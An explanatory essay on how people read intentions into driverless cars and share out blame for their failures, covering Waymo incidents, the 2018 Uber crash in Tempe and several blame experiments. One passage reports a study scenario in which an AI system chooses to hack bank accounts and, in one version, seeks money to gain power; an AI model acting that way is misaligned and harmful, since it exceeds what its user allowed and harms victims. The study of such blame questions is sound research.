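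The sample was small, and only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group reported noticing that the car had no driver. Some of the others may have been rating what they took to be an ordinary car, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. The statistical test for bad behaviour appears to have treated each participant's four ratings as if they came from four different people, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The study also used still pictures, which leave out the timing and motion that make a car look evasive, and participants had already read in the captions what the car was doing.

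The wording of the question matters most. Both groups rated "the car's behavior". When a man is at the wheel, everyone understands this to mean the man's behaviour. Participants in the driverless group could have answered about the car or about whoever programmed it, and nobody asked them which. In 2017 Thellman and Ziemke, working with Annika Silvervarg, had run the same kind of test on a humanoid robot in a kitchen, with 90 participants. People agreed about the robot's behaviour almost as much as about a person's. Their paper, *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, suggested that a human shape might make a machine easier to read than an automated vehicle. The lower agreement about the car is consistent with that, though the two studies used different behaviours.

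### Explaining a car by its purpose

Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 Americans to describe and explain a car's behavior in their own words. The researchers made 14 animated driving scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long and seen from above, with one car in blue. In one scene, a ball rolls out from behind a truck, the blue car brakes sharply, and a child follows the ball. In another, the car slows for a sharp bend. Each participant watched seven scenes and wrote, for each one, a plain description, an explanation of why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, an explanation of what influenced it, and an account of what would have had to change for it to act differently. The study described the blue vehicle as a "self-driving car" to half of the participants and as just a "car" to the others.

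A second group then rated the explanations, but not the plain descriptions. The published paper reports 382 people in this group, while an abstract of *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* reports 356. The difference of 26 matches the number of people the researchers excluded for failing attention checks.

Raters scored explanations of the car's purpose and explanations of what influenced it slightly higher than explanations of what would have had to change for the car to act differently. The margins were almost the same (0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model). For a scene in which the car turns a corner and stops at a crossing, one writer explained that it acted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, which received an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. Another wrote that two waiting pedestrians had influenced the car to stop and that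 the tight turn had required it to slow, which received 4.78.

Raters scored how far each explanation dealt with the car's "goal(s), desire(s), or intention(s)". Of everything the researchers measured, this score best predicted how good the raters thought the explanation was and whether they thought it helped them judge when to trust the car. This held even for explanations written in answer to questions other than the one about purpose. Even when writers were asked only to describe what the car did, 38 per cent of their descriptions contained phrases such as "in order to" or "to let".

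Whether the writer had been explaining a "self-driving car" or a "car" made no detectable difference. This shows that people write about the two in the same way, but not that they judge explanations of human and automated driving alike. The writers explaining a "car" were not told that a person was driving, and the questions put to the raters called every car self-driving.

The study's design also encouraged participants to write about goals, since they knew the blue car's destination and one of the four prompts mentioned "its goal". Many of the purpose phrases also implied little intent. The most common by far was "wait to", and a car can wait to turn without wanting anything. However, the cars in these scenes drove sensibly, and surprise makes people look harder for a mind, so the study may understate how much purpose people would see in a car that did something bizarre. It does show that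 people ordinarily describe cars in traffic in terms of purpose, even before anything has gone wrong.

### A figure of speech or a belief

Gyevnar and colleagues accept that people may find it convenient to reason as if a machine had mental states without believing that it has any. They give the example of someone who says that a laptop "won't talk to the printer". Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke make the same point with a cartoon. Viewers understand that Donald Duck is angry with the chipmunks for trying to steal his pancakes, without thinking that he exists.

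The philosopher Edoardo Datteri argues in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) that, on a plausible reading, attributing a mental state to a robot means believing that the robot has it, not just saying a sentence with "wants" in it. By that standard, neither the Swedish ratings nor the American explanations establish that anyone attributed intentions to a car, because they record only how people talk and fill in questionnaires.

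In the pilot study *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 Swedish speakers whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions. Three people (4.5 per cent) said they do, 47 (71 per cent) said they lack genuine ones, and 16 (24 per cent) didn't know. When asked whether robots could ever have thoughts and intentions, 12 said yes. Participants then considered fifteen statements about the nature of thinking and answered this second question again, and all but six gave the same answer.

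The question was about robots in general, and a convenience sample of Swedes may not resemble the people who film Waymos in Phoenix. But the answers make it seem unlikely that most people who say a car "wants" something mean it literally. A yes-or-no question would have hidden the quarter who didn't know, and theirs may be the views a dramatic video could shift.

Robotaxi riders seem to switch easily between describing the car as if it had feelings and describing it as a machine without them. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people in China who had recently used the services. One of them, a 28-year-old man in Guangzhou, complained that the car "doesn't dare" to compete for lanes, while other cars dare to cut in front of it. He also liked that a robotaxi, unlike an irritable human driver, "doesn't show emotions". He was almost certainly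 using "dare" as a quick word for cautious driving, since the two remarks taken literally would describe a timid car without feelings. He also used the word for the other cars, where it could only refer to their drivers.

A rider in Wuhan who had taken between 20 and 30 trips said that if you are not at the exact pick-up point, the car drives straight past and you end up running after it. He blamed the service's fixed pick-up points and did not suggest that the car was avoiding him. Experience may well teach people to explain what a car does by its design, but one rider's account can't establish that, and all 18 riders interviewed were in their twenties or just under 20. The interviews also leave out people who share streets with robotaxis but never ride in them, and who have less chance to learn how the cars work.

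Researchers could test whether people mean it literally when they say a car is escaping by showing them the first half of a ride like the one in Chandler and asking them to predict the second half. Someone who really believed the van was fleeing would expect it to avoid the next rescuer too, perhaps by taking a side street, while someone using "escape" as shorthand would expect it to keep heading for its destination whether or not anyone was chasing it. Johnson's talk of an escape was probably shorthand, since he was happy to keep riding. None of these studies ran such a test.

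People can also see a car as capable of right and wrong while believing it has little of a mind. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 American adults to rate a selection of 26 things, including animals, objects and 14 AI systems. One was a Tesla with its Full Self-Driving software, which the researchers described as working with human supervision. People rated its capacity to plan and control itself about the same as a chicken's, and its capacity to feel pleasure or pain no higher than a robot vacuum cleaner's. On moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, it scored 55 out of 100, the highest of all the AI systems and not reliably different from a chimpanzee's score.

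The wording of the questions may explain part of that score. One question was how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person. Because a car can kill someone and a chess program can't, people may have been rating how serious the harm would be. The other was how much the thing would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome, and some respondents may have been thinking of the supervising driver or Tesla. Still, people apparently don't have to think a car has much of a mind before they are willing to say it did wrong.

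## How do news reports and companies describe these failures, and does the wording shift blame?

Most people learn about a driverless car failure from a headline, perhaps with a sentence from the company further down the article, and the two seldom use the same vocabulary. Two incidents involving Waymo, and a list of others from 2026, show how far the wording can differ from what happened.

### Eight laps of a car park

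In December 2024 Mike Johns, an artificial intelligence consultant, was on his way to the Phoenix airport when his Waymo circled a car park in Scottsdale, Arizona, eight times while he sat belted in, filming. A support agent told him over the car's speakers that it might have a "routing issue" and that she could not control it but was trying to pull it over. She also told him to try the app on his phone. He estimated that the trouble lasted five to seven minutes, and he nearly missed his flight.

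The full headline of Lake's Fortune article, *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, describes the cab driving in circles "endlessly". The opening line and the photo caption both use "going rogue".

The headline's phrase "losing control" is an odd description of what Johns's cab did. It normally means that a driver can no longer steer, but the cab had no driver, and driving eight laps of a car park without hitting anything takes competent steering. The software was probably controlling the car well enough but sending it to the wrong place, which is closer to what the agent told him. But when she called it a "routing issue", she gave a man who wanted to get out no idea of what the car would do next or who was going to stop it.

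Johns thought a friend was playing a prank on him, then asked the agent whether someone had hacked the car. He later wrote on LinkedIn that the vehicle "said to heck with GPS", as if it had rebelled. He also suspected that the agent was a "fake human" because she kept avoiding his questions. Both descriptions fit the research on surprise, since the car had stopped behaving predictably and the agent's replies were too predictable.

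### A car at the farmers' market

At about 8:40 a.m. on Sunday 20 September 2026, an empty Waymo drove into the South Pearl Street Farmers Market in Denver. Vendors were setting up, and the market was due to open in twenty minutes. Nobody was hurt, and the market's manager, Nicole Jarman, said the car had not been driving recklessly.

News headlines used different verbs for a driverless Waymo's entry into a Denver farmers market. TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) suggests aimless movement. WGAU's *Driverless Waymo rolls through Denver farmers market* (2026) uses a plainer verb, although the summary beneath calls the car "the wayward Waymo". Carscoops' *Driverless Waymo Crashes Denver Farmers Market, Thankfully Not Literally* (2026) puns on gatecrashing. The most forceful headline is Charles's (2026) *A Waymo Drove Through Barricades Into A Colorado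 Farmers Market*, which adds that vendors could do nothing to stop the car.

Reports differ on how the car got past the barricades. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo vehicle drove through the South Pearl Street Farmers Market* (2026), an entry in an incident registry, gives two accounts. Market organisers told the local station Denver7 that the car drove around the barricades. Another station, KDVR, reported that people had moved them aside for vendors' vehicles, and that the Waymo followed one of those vehicles past a "Road Closed" sign. TechSpot attributes to Jarman the claim that the barricades had been moved aside. The car doesn't hit a barricade in either account, though "drove through barricades" will suggest to most readers that it did.

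"Wandered" is wrong in a different way. Waymo says the car was already heading for a destination on South Pearl Street when the setup began. If so, it had a destination throughout but no sign that going there had become a bad idea. The most informative verb in the coverage is KDVR's "followed", which none of the four headlines uses.

The accounts also differ over how the car got out. WGAU credits market staff, who "were able to guide" it back to the street. Waymo told reporters that its system had recognised the situation and driven the car out of the market. Both could be partly true, since a car can respond to people waving at it.

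Charles adds that there was no one for police to ticket, but that depends on the law as well as the empty seat. TechSpot points out that California now lets police send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

### "Robotaxis gone rogue"

In May 2026 the radio host Jerry Reynolds made a comic list of nine of the year's incidents in *Wacky Waymo Adventures*, subtitled "Robotaxis Gone Rogue" (Reynolds, 2026). He compared the year to watching your uncle assemble flat-pack furniture after three margaritas.

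Reynolds jokes that the robotaxi in the San Antonio flood took the road safety slogan "Turn Around, Don't Drown" as "more of a friendly suggestion". The joke works by treating the car as a person who read the warning and ignored it. Reynolds also reports the recall notice's description of a car that slowed for the water and kept going. Someone who read only the joke would think one car had been reckless, when the whole fleet had the weakness.

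The label "rogue" fits some of the nine cases badly. In Santa Monica, a child ran out from behind a parked SUV, and a Waymo braked sharply before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Regulators were still reviewing the case and may find that the car was going too fast for a street beside a school, but a car that brakes for a child has not gone rogue. In Atlanta, dozens of empty Waymos circled a residential street on more than one occasion. They were probably following their routing instructions, which would explain why so many cars did the same thing.

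Reynolds was fairer than his subtitle, noting Waymo's claim to be safer overall than human drivers and its roughly 500,000 paid rides a week, and conceding that people do dumb things behind the wheel every day. Thompson's November headline about the freeway recall used the same label for a much narrower problem. The label covers failures involving a flood, a braking car, a routing error and a row of cones, and a reader who remembers only the label would not guess that these failures need four different repairs.

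### The Waymo Driver

Waymo calls the hardware and software that drive its cars "the Waymo Driver", a product with numbered versions. KOSI 101's *Waymo brings self-driving cars to Denver streets* repeats the company's announcement that its Denver fleet would include Jaguars with the fifth-generation Driver and Zeekr vehicles with the sixth.

Waymo credits the Driver when things go well but tends not to mention it when things go wrong. Lake quotes a claim on Waymo's safety page that the Driver is "already reducing traffic injuries and fatalities". The agent told Johns about a "routing issue", and Waymo told NBC News that it was dealing with "this routing behavior" in Atlanta. After the first recall over freeway construction zones, Denver7 quoted a spokesperson who said the company had "identified an area of improvement" in its performance in those zones. The same statement gave Waymo's mission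 as being "the world's most trusted driver".

Denver7 also reported that the spokesperson described the recall as notice that the company intended to improve its software. That is true, but it leaves out that a company issuing a recall concedes a safety defect.

The contrast rests on only a handful of statements, and Waymo has sometimes done the reverse. Its school bus notice used a verb of thought to describe a failure, saying the software "reasoned that it should proceed". After the Chandler ride, it blamed its own staff. Engineers and lawyers presumably write the recall notices and press officers write the statements, so the difference may come from who is writing. Even so, a company that calls its product a driver has little basis for objecting when journalists describe it as one.

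### What researchers have counted

A few striking headlines may not be typical of press coverage, so judging what is normal requires reading many reports. The best evidence on press reports about automated driving comes from Germany.

Schwarz and Faj (2025), in *Public versus individual autonomous mobility*, analysed 503 articles that German newspapers and news sites published between January 2018 and February 2023. Trained coders recorded the topic of each article, the risks and benefits it mentioned, who stood to gain or lose, whom it held responsible, its overall verdict and any action it called for. A clustering program then grouped articles with similar patterns. Three groups emerged:

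| Type of coverage | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Neutral stories about traffic and business | 37% |
| Benefits of science and technology | 34% |
| Concerns about safety and regulation | 29% |

Most of the coverage was neutral or favourable. Worried articles came in bursts, the largest in March 2018, after an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe. One headline that month was "Robot car kills woman", though the car had a human safety driver at the wheel. National outlets used the safety frame in 54 per cent of their articles and regional ones in 25 per cent. The subject made an even bigger difference. Safety concerns dominated 41 per cent of the articles on self-driving cars or the technology in general, but only 8 per cent of those on automated buses, many of which were local pilot projects.

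Schwarz and Faj also summarise two earlier analyses. Penmetsa and colleagues ran sentiment software over more than 1.7 million American news articles from 2016 to 2022. They found the most coverage and marked spikes of negativity in 2018, which they attributed to several crashes. A smaller German analysis of online newspapers in 2017 and 2018 found that most articles were neutral. The rest tended to have negative headlines but fairly positive text, so people who only skim would get a more negative impression.

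These analyses measured tone and topic rather than verbs, so they don't show how often the press writes about cars as though they had intentions. Schwarz and Faj recorded whether articles blamed risks on the vehicle, its users, companies or politicians, but merged the four into one factor before looking for patterns. Their three groups therefore don't show whether worried articles blamed the car or the company. Their database search also required a word such as "autonomous" or "driverless" in the title, so it could miss a story whose headline used only a nickname. About 46 per cent of the articles gave no level of automation, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a human was supposed to be driving.

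### The driver who drops out of the sentence

Researchers who study ordinary crashes have paid much closer attention to grammar. *Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting* (Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues, 2019) examined 200 American local news reports from early 2018, half about pedestrians and half about cyclists. Of the 416 sentences that described the crash, about a third had no agent, as in "a pedestrian was hit". When a sentence mentioned the driver or the vehicle, it named the vehicle 81 per cent of the time. More than a quarter of the articles never mentioned a driver. Even hit-and-run reports used wording such as "the vehicle drove away".

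Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, asks why people say "a car hit a person" but never "a hammer hit a person". The car wording is so familiar that it takes effort to notice. Linguists call this metonymy, in which one thing stands in for another associated with it, as "the press" does for journalists. Here "a car" stands in for the driver, whom the sentence doesn't mention.

In 2019, Goddard, Ralph and two colleagues gave Americans different versions of one crash report to test whether the wording changes what readers think (*Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*). Von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the design in German in *Language Matters* (2025), with 1,537 people recruited to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Each person read one of three versions of an invented story in which a driver kills a pedestrian, then divided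 responsibility into shares totalling 100 per cent.

| Version | Headline (translated) | Driver | Pedestrian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual newspaper style | Pedestrian hit by car – dead | 43.5% | 48.9% | 7.5% |
| Driver named | Driver hits pedestrian – dead | 48.1% | 44.4% | 7.5% |
| Driver named, with context | Driver hits pedestrian – already five pedestrians killed this year | 54.8% | 33.2% | 12.0% |

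Only the first step, from 43.5 to 48.1, bears on wording. The effect is real but small, about a fifth of the typical spread in people's answers. The second version also replaced "accident" with "collision" and dropped a German construction in which the victim roughly "got himself" injured, so nobody can say how much of the 4.6 points came from naming the driver.

The second step is larger, but much of it involves the facts reported rather than the wording. The third version told readers that the street had no pedestrian crossing and that drivers there often broke the speed limit. It no longer said that the pedestrian was in the road "for as yet unknown reasons", or that the driver had "overlooked" him. Someone who blames the driver more after learning this is responding to evidence. Support for punishment also rose. When asked to imagine that a court had sentenced the driver, 22 per cent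 of those who read the first version thought no penalty was appropriate, compared with 11.5 per cent of those who read the third.

The American effect seems to have been bigger. Pedal Love's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary for campaigners, reports that blame on the victim fell 30 per cent when the text focused on the driver. The comparable German fall was about 9 per cent, from 48.9 to 44.4. Part of the gap may come from the starting point, because the American version in the usual style said the victim wore dark clothing and the German one did not.

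These researchers recommend mentioning the driver, which is impossible when the car has none. When nobody was driving, "a car hit a pedestrian" is literally true rather than a figure of speech. The sentence leaves out the people who released the software, chose the roads or responded from another state to the car's request for guidance. It is still accurate, so an editor has no obvious reason to correct it.

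Crash reports usually include the self-driving company's name, which they don't do for most carmakers, but they use it as the name of the car. "A Waymo drove into the market" sounds normal and "Waymo drove a car into the market" sounds strange, even though Waymo owned the car, supplied its software and was running its trip. The company's driving system is also called "the Waymo Driver", so in a report on one of these crashes, "the driver hit a pedestrian" would refer to a product where readers would normally expect a person.

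On 27 August 2026, a motorist in Denver hit the back of a stopped vehicle and pushed it into a stopped, empty Waymo. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* describes the motorist as "a (human) driver" and the Waymo as "an empty vehicle driving on its own". Adding "(human)" sensibly clarifies that a person was driving the first car. "On its own" is accurate in that nobody was inside the Waymo, but it misleadingly leaves out the company's role in operating it.

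A report can name the company as the actor without prejudging who was at fault. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola make this point about human drivers, noting that "driver hits pedestrian" is accurate even for a crash on a motorway, where the pedestrian should not have been. Similarly, a report on the Denver incident can say that Waymo's car entered a closed street and leave open how much of the fault lay with whoever moved the barricades.

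### "Autonomous robot" or "machine"

If a report presents the machine as the one that acted, people may blame the machine and may also blame the humans less. Dawtry and Callan (2023) tested both effects in *Hazardous machinery*.

In the first experiment, 145 people each read eight short accounts of accidents, drawn from 24 scenarios. In one, a metal rod impaled a worker in the shoulder as he or she repaired a conveyor belt. Half the accounts that each person read attributed the injury to an "autonomous robot" and half to a "machine", with nothing else changed. On scales from 1 to 7, participants then rated the robot or machine's agency, such as whether it could exert self-control, and how much it and a human manager were each to blame.

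Participants gave the "autonomous robot" 0.27 points more agency and 0.29 points more blame. The manager's blame differed by only 0.03 points, well within chance. A second experiment with 143 people found similar gaps for the machines, 0.30 and 0.35. Its participants blamed both kinds of machine even though they rated the machines' ability to feel anything as close to zero.

Dawtry and Callan argue that the label makes people see more agency in the machine, which leads them to assign it more blame. In the first experiment, perceived agency accounted statistically for roughly half of the extra blame. They supported this with a third experiment, in which 282 people read about a military robot involved in a girl's death. Some read that it had sophisticated sensors and little human oversight, and others that it was more basic. People rated the sophisticated robot about a point higher on agency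 and 0.58 points higher on blame, while blame for the commanding officer and for the operator did not differ between versions. In both experiments that asked about blame for people, the people received far more blame than the robot.

These experiments are decent evidence that a label can add blame to a machine, but weaker evidence that wording protects people or companies. The manager was described as "directly responsible" for employees' health and safety, which would keep the manager's blame fixed whatever the robot was called. None of the experiments included questions about the manufacturer, the party that matters most for a driverless car. The word "autonomous" also describes how a machine works, and a machine that runs without supervision really might be more at fault than one that somebody was operating.

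The two sets of experiments also measured blame differently. Von Schneidemesser and Caviola made people divide 100 per cent of the blame, so giving the driver more meant giving someone else less. Dawtry and Callan used separate scales, and their participants blamed the robot more without blaming the manager less. Wording can therefore shift blame when people have to divide it, but may simply increase the total when they rate each party separately. Courts that apportion damages do something like the former, while people reading the news probably judge each party separately.

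Neither paper tested the word "rogue". Unlike "autonomous robot", it is an accusation, so its effect could be larger. Readers might equally dismiss it as a joke, as many of Joel Johnson's viewers presumably did. A good test would use one real event, such as the one in Denver, and separately vary whether the car "went rogue" or "followed a vendor's vehicle" and whether the text described the company as playing a part. Researchers would then ask readers about blame in both ways, with Waymo, its remote staff, the market's staff and the car as options.

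### When a verb of purpose is the right one

Banning such verbs and writing only about systems and their outputs would be a mistake, as friendly coverage shows. Axios' *What it's like to ride a Waymo in Denver* (2026) describes a first ride in a car that was "surprisingly decisive" and good at the small judgment calls that drivers make. The car crept forward at a stop sign for a better view of the traffic. When another vehicle left it stranded in a junction as the light turned red, it checked behind itself and backed up behind the line.

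To describe the car's behavior at the stop sign mechanically, a writer would have to say that the planning software selected a slow forward movement that reduced the area hidden from its sensors. That is also a guess about the software. "For a better view" is shorter and lets a reader predict what the car will do at the next blind junction. Gyevnar and colleagues found that people use such phrases unprompted. Anyone who accepts "decisive" but objects to "rogue" must therefore have a reason other than a rule against treating cars as agents.

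One way to judge the wording is by whether it helps people predict what the car will do. A market worker in Denver who reads that the car "wandered" in learns nothing about what to do differently next Sunday, while one who reads that it "drove through barricades" might put up heavier barricades. If KDVR is right that the car "followed" a vendor's vehicle, workers could close the gap after each vendor or post someone there, which is cheap and might work. In Chandler, a rescue crew told "it is still trying to finish his trip" would have known to get the trip cancelled before anyone walked up to the van, but a crew told "it is trying to escape" would have had reason to run.

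A writer can use a verb of purpose and still name the company, as in "Waymo's car followed a vendor's vehicle past a Road Closed sign." Readers learn who was operating the car, what it did and why it might do it again. At eleven words, the sentence is nine words shorter than Charles's headline.

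## Who gets blamed, and who is responsible?

Headlines can shift blame a little, but who was close by when the car failed probably matters more. The Waymos in Chandler and Denver had nobody at the wheel. The test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel, who is the only person convicted over the crash.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automated driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account. The federal investigators had the car's own record of what its software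 computed, which outsiders rarely see.

The car was traveling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg, about 350 feet away and 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car at that speed can stop in well under half that distance. For most of the remaining time, the software kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
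| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
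| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record it could not calculate how she was moving, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It therefore predicted that she would stay in the lane beside the car, either motionless or heading the same way as the car, while she was walking steadily across the road.

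The software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's test operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. For such cases, Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking, a delay called "action suppression", to keep false alarms from making it brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real, or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun. When the delay ended, the software would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and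 began to slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The SUV had Volvo's emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't choose between two sets of commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly and had an obvious interest in the result. Still, its system could have saved her even if it had performed much worse than in the simulations.

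Uber's software reported no fault during the trip in which its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The software discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her, which engineers call a functional insufficiency. It also held back the brakes, as Uber had designed it to do.

### The operator and her employer

Vasquez was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. She had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been monitoring the tablet that showed the car's route. The tablet recorded no input from her at that point, and records from her streaming account show a television programme playing for the whole trip. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the programme and had been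 reading work messages on another phone.

By either account, the operator was not watching the road. Police restaged the scene at the same time of night, and the officer driving the SUV could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

Uber banned its operators from using phones and filmed them while they worked, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings. Uber had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017, which let it run more cars. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000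 staff but no safety department.

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which is called automation complacency. The NTSB called her distraction a typical example and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. It still named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax supervision of testing.

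The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, but prosecutors also put more responsibility on Vasquez, the operator, than on Uber. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

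### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash and was written when criminal charges against the operator were only a possibility. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the moral and legal force of a failure, which protects the system's reputation and the people who built it. A "moral crumple zone", as she defines it, appears when others pin responsibility on someone who had limited control over what the system did. This may happen without anyone planning it.

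Her clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Early press reports blamed human error. Later inquiries described poor control-room design, and it came out that managers had ignored trouble with the plant's filters and cut corners on valve tests. Many people still blamed the operators.

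The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea less neatly. The operators at Three Mile Island made a bad decision because they had bad information, while Vasquez could have seen Herzberg by looking up. She had real control of the car and failed to use it, so it is hard to fault the court for holding her responsible. Elish's idea does explain why others faced so few consequences. Uber's managers removed the second crew member, and its engineers built the pause in braking. Those decisions made safety depend more on one person's attention, and Vasquez was the one convicted when hers lapsed.

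A Waymo has no operator in the seat to blame, but it does have remote staff. As far as anyone knows, the remote workers in the Chandler and Austin cases made mistakes. But they were answering questions from the software about a street they saw only through the car's cameras, and someone else had decided how much weight the software would give their answers. If a remote worker's wrong answer leads to a death, that worker could easily become the next crumple zone.

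### How people share out the blame

Six months before Herzberg died, psychologists and computer scientists asked people about almost exactly this kind of crash. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) described cars with a main driver and a backup driver meant to correct the main driver's mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories the main driver was steering safely and the backup swerved into a pedestrian. In others the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup did nothing. Participants rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

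When only one driver made a mistake, that driver took most of the blame, whether human or machine, with no reliable difference between the two. When both made a mistake, as in Tempe, people blamed the human more. A machine that was the main driver scored 57 when its backup was human and 68 when its backup was another machine, although it behaved the same way in both cases. In a second experiment, a fully automated car with no human driver scored 76, while a machine with a human backup scored 60.

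The team eventually ran five experiments, and the size of the effect varied a great deal.

| What participants read | Number of people | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories about four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| Short stories, with ordinary and fully automated cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| Dilemmas in which the car must hit either one pedestrian or five | 389 | 3.6 |
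| Mock newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| Mock newspaper articles, nationally representative American sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The last experiment is the best guide to public opinion, and its gap is small. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly in crashes like this, and wanted federal rules to make up for it. A 17-point gap would justify that worry much better than a 2.6-point gap. They also combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so their results cannot show whether people had the car or the company in mind.

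Peng Liu and Yong Du found the opposite pattern. For *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2021), they ran four experiments in which 1,045 people judged crashes of partly automated cars. The crashes did the same harm, but were caused by either the human or the automation. When the automation had caused the crash, people judged it more harshly, blamed the automation and its makers more than they blamed a human who had done the same, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. Liu and Du attributed part of this difference to emotion, because crashes caused by automation upset people more.

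Much of the conflict arises because the two teams compared different things. Liu and Du compared two crashes, one caused by a human and one by a machine. Awad and colleagues found extra blame for humans when they compared a human and a machine driver in the same crash, both of whom had failed. Someone could consistently think that a machine's mistake is worse than a person's and also that a person who was there to catch the machine's mistake, and didn't, deserves more blame than the machine. Some conflict remains, because when only one driver was at fault, Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference between human and machine, while Liu and Du did.

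Blame also seems to depend on how much the machine decides for itself, according to *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026). The experiments were about crime rather than driving. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money for its user, then rated how much the AI and the user were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

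| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| User asked for money, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI much more when it chose the means. They didn't blame it any more when it also chose the goal, even though that version was the closest to an AI going rogue, since it wanted money in order to gain power. A robotaxi resembles the middle version, because the passenger picks the destination and the software picks the path. This suggests that people would blame the car far more than the passenger, though a passenger who asks for a ride to the airport has done even less to invite trouble than someone who tells a machine to make money.

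Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. Participants then saw the human as the greater cause, even though each had done what the other did before. So people do not simply blame whoever acts. When the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, participants judged the developer to be a major cause. They then saw the user as less of a cause, but not the AI. At least in this story, participants were willing to hold both the machine and its maker responsible, which bears on the worry that blaming a machine protects its maker.

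One paper's review of earlier work lists two driving studies, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed automated systems more than humans, and a 2025 health-care study that found little difference. No single rule fits all these results. Blame seems to depend on who made a mistake, who was free to act differently and whether a human was supposed to be watching.

### The child in Santa Monica

People can blame a driverless car even when somebody else caused the crash. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), asked people about accidents in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants still held its maker more liable than a human driver, or the maker of an ordinary car, in the same position. The researchers think this is because a driverless car stands out in the story, so people are more likely to consider what it might have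 done to avoid the crash than what an ordinary driver might have done.

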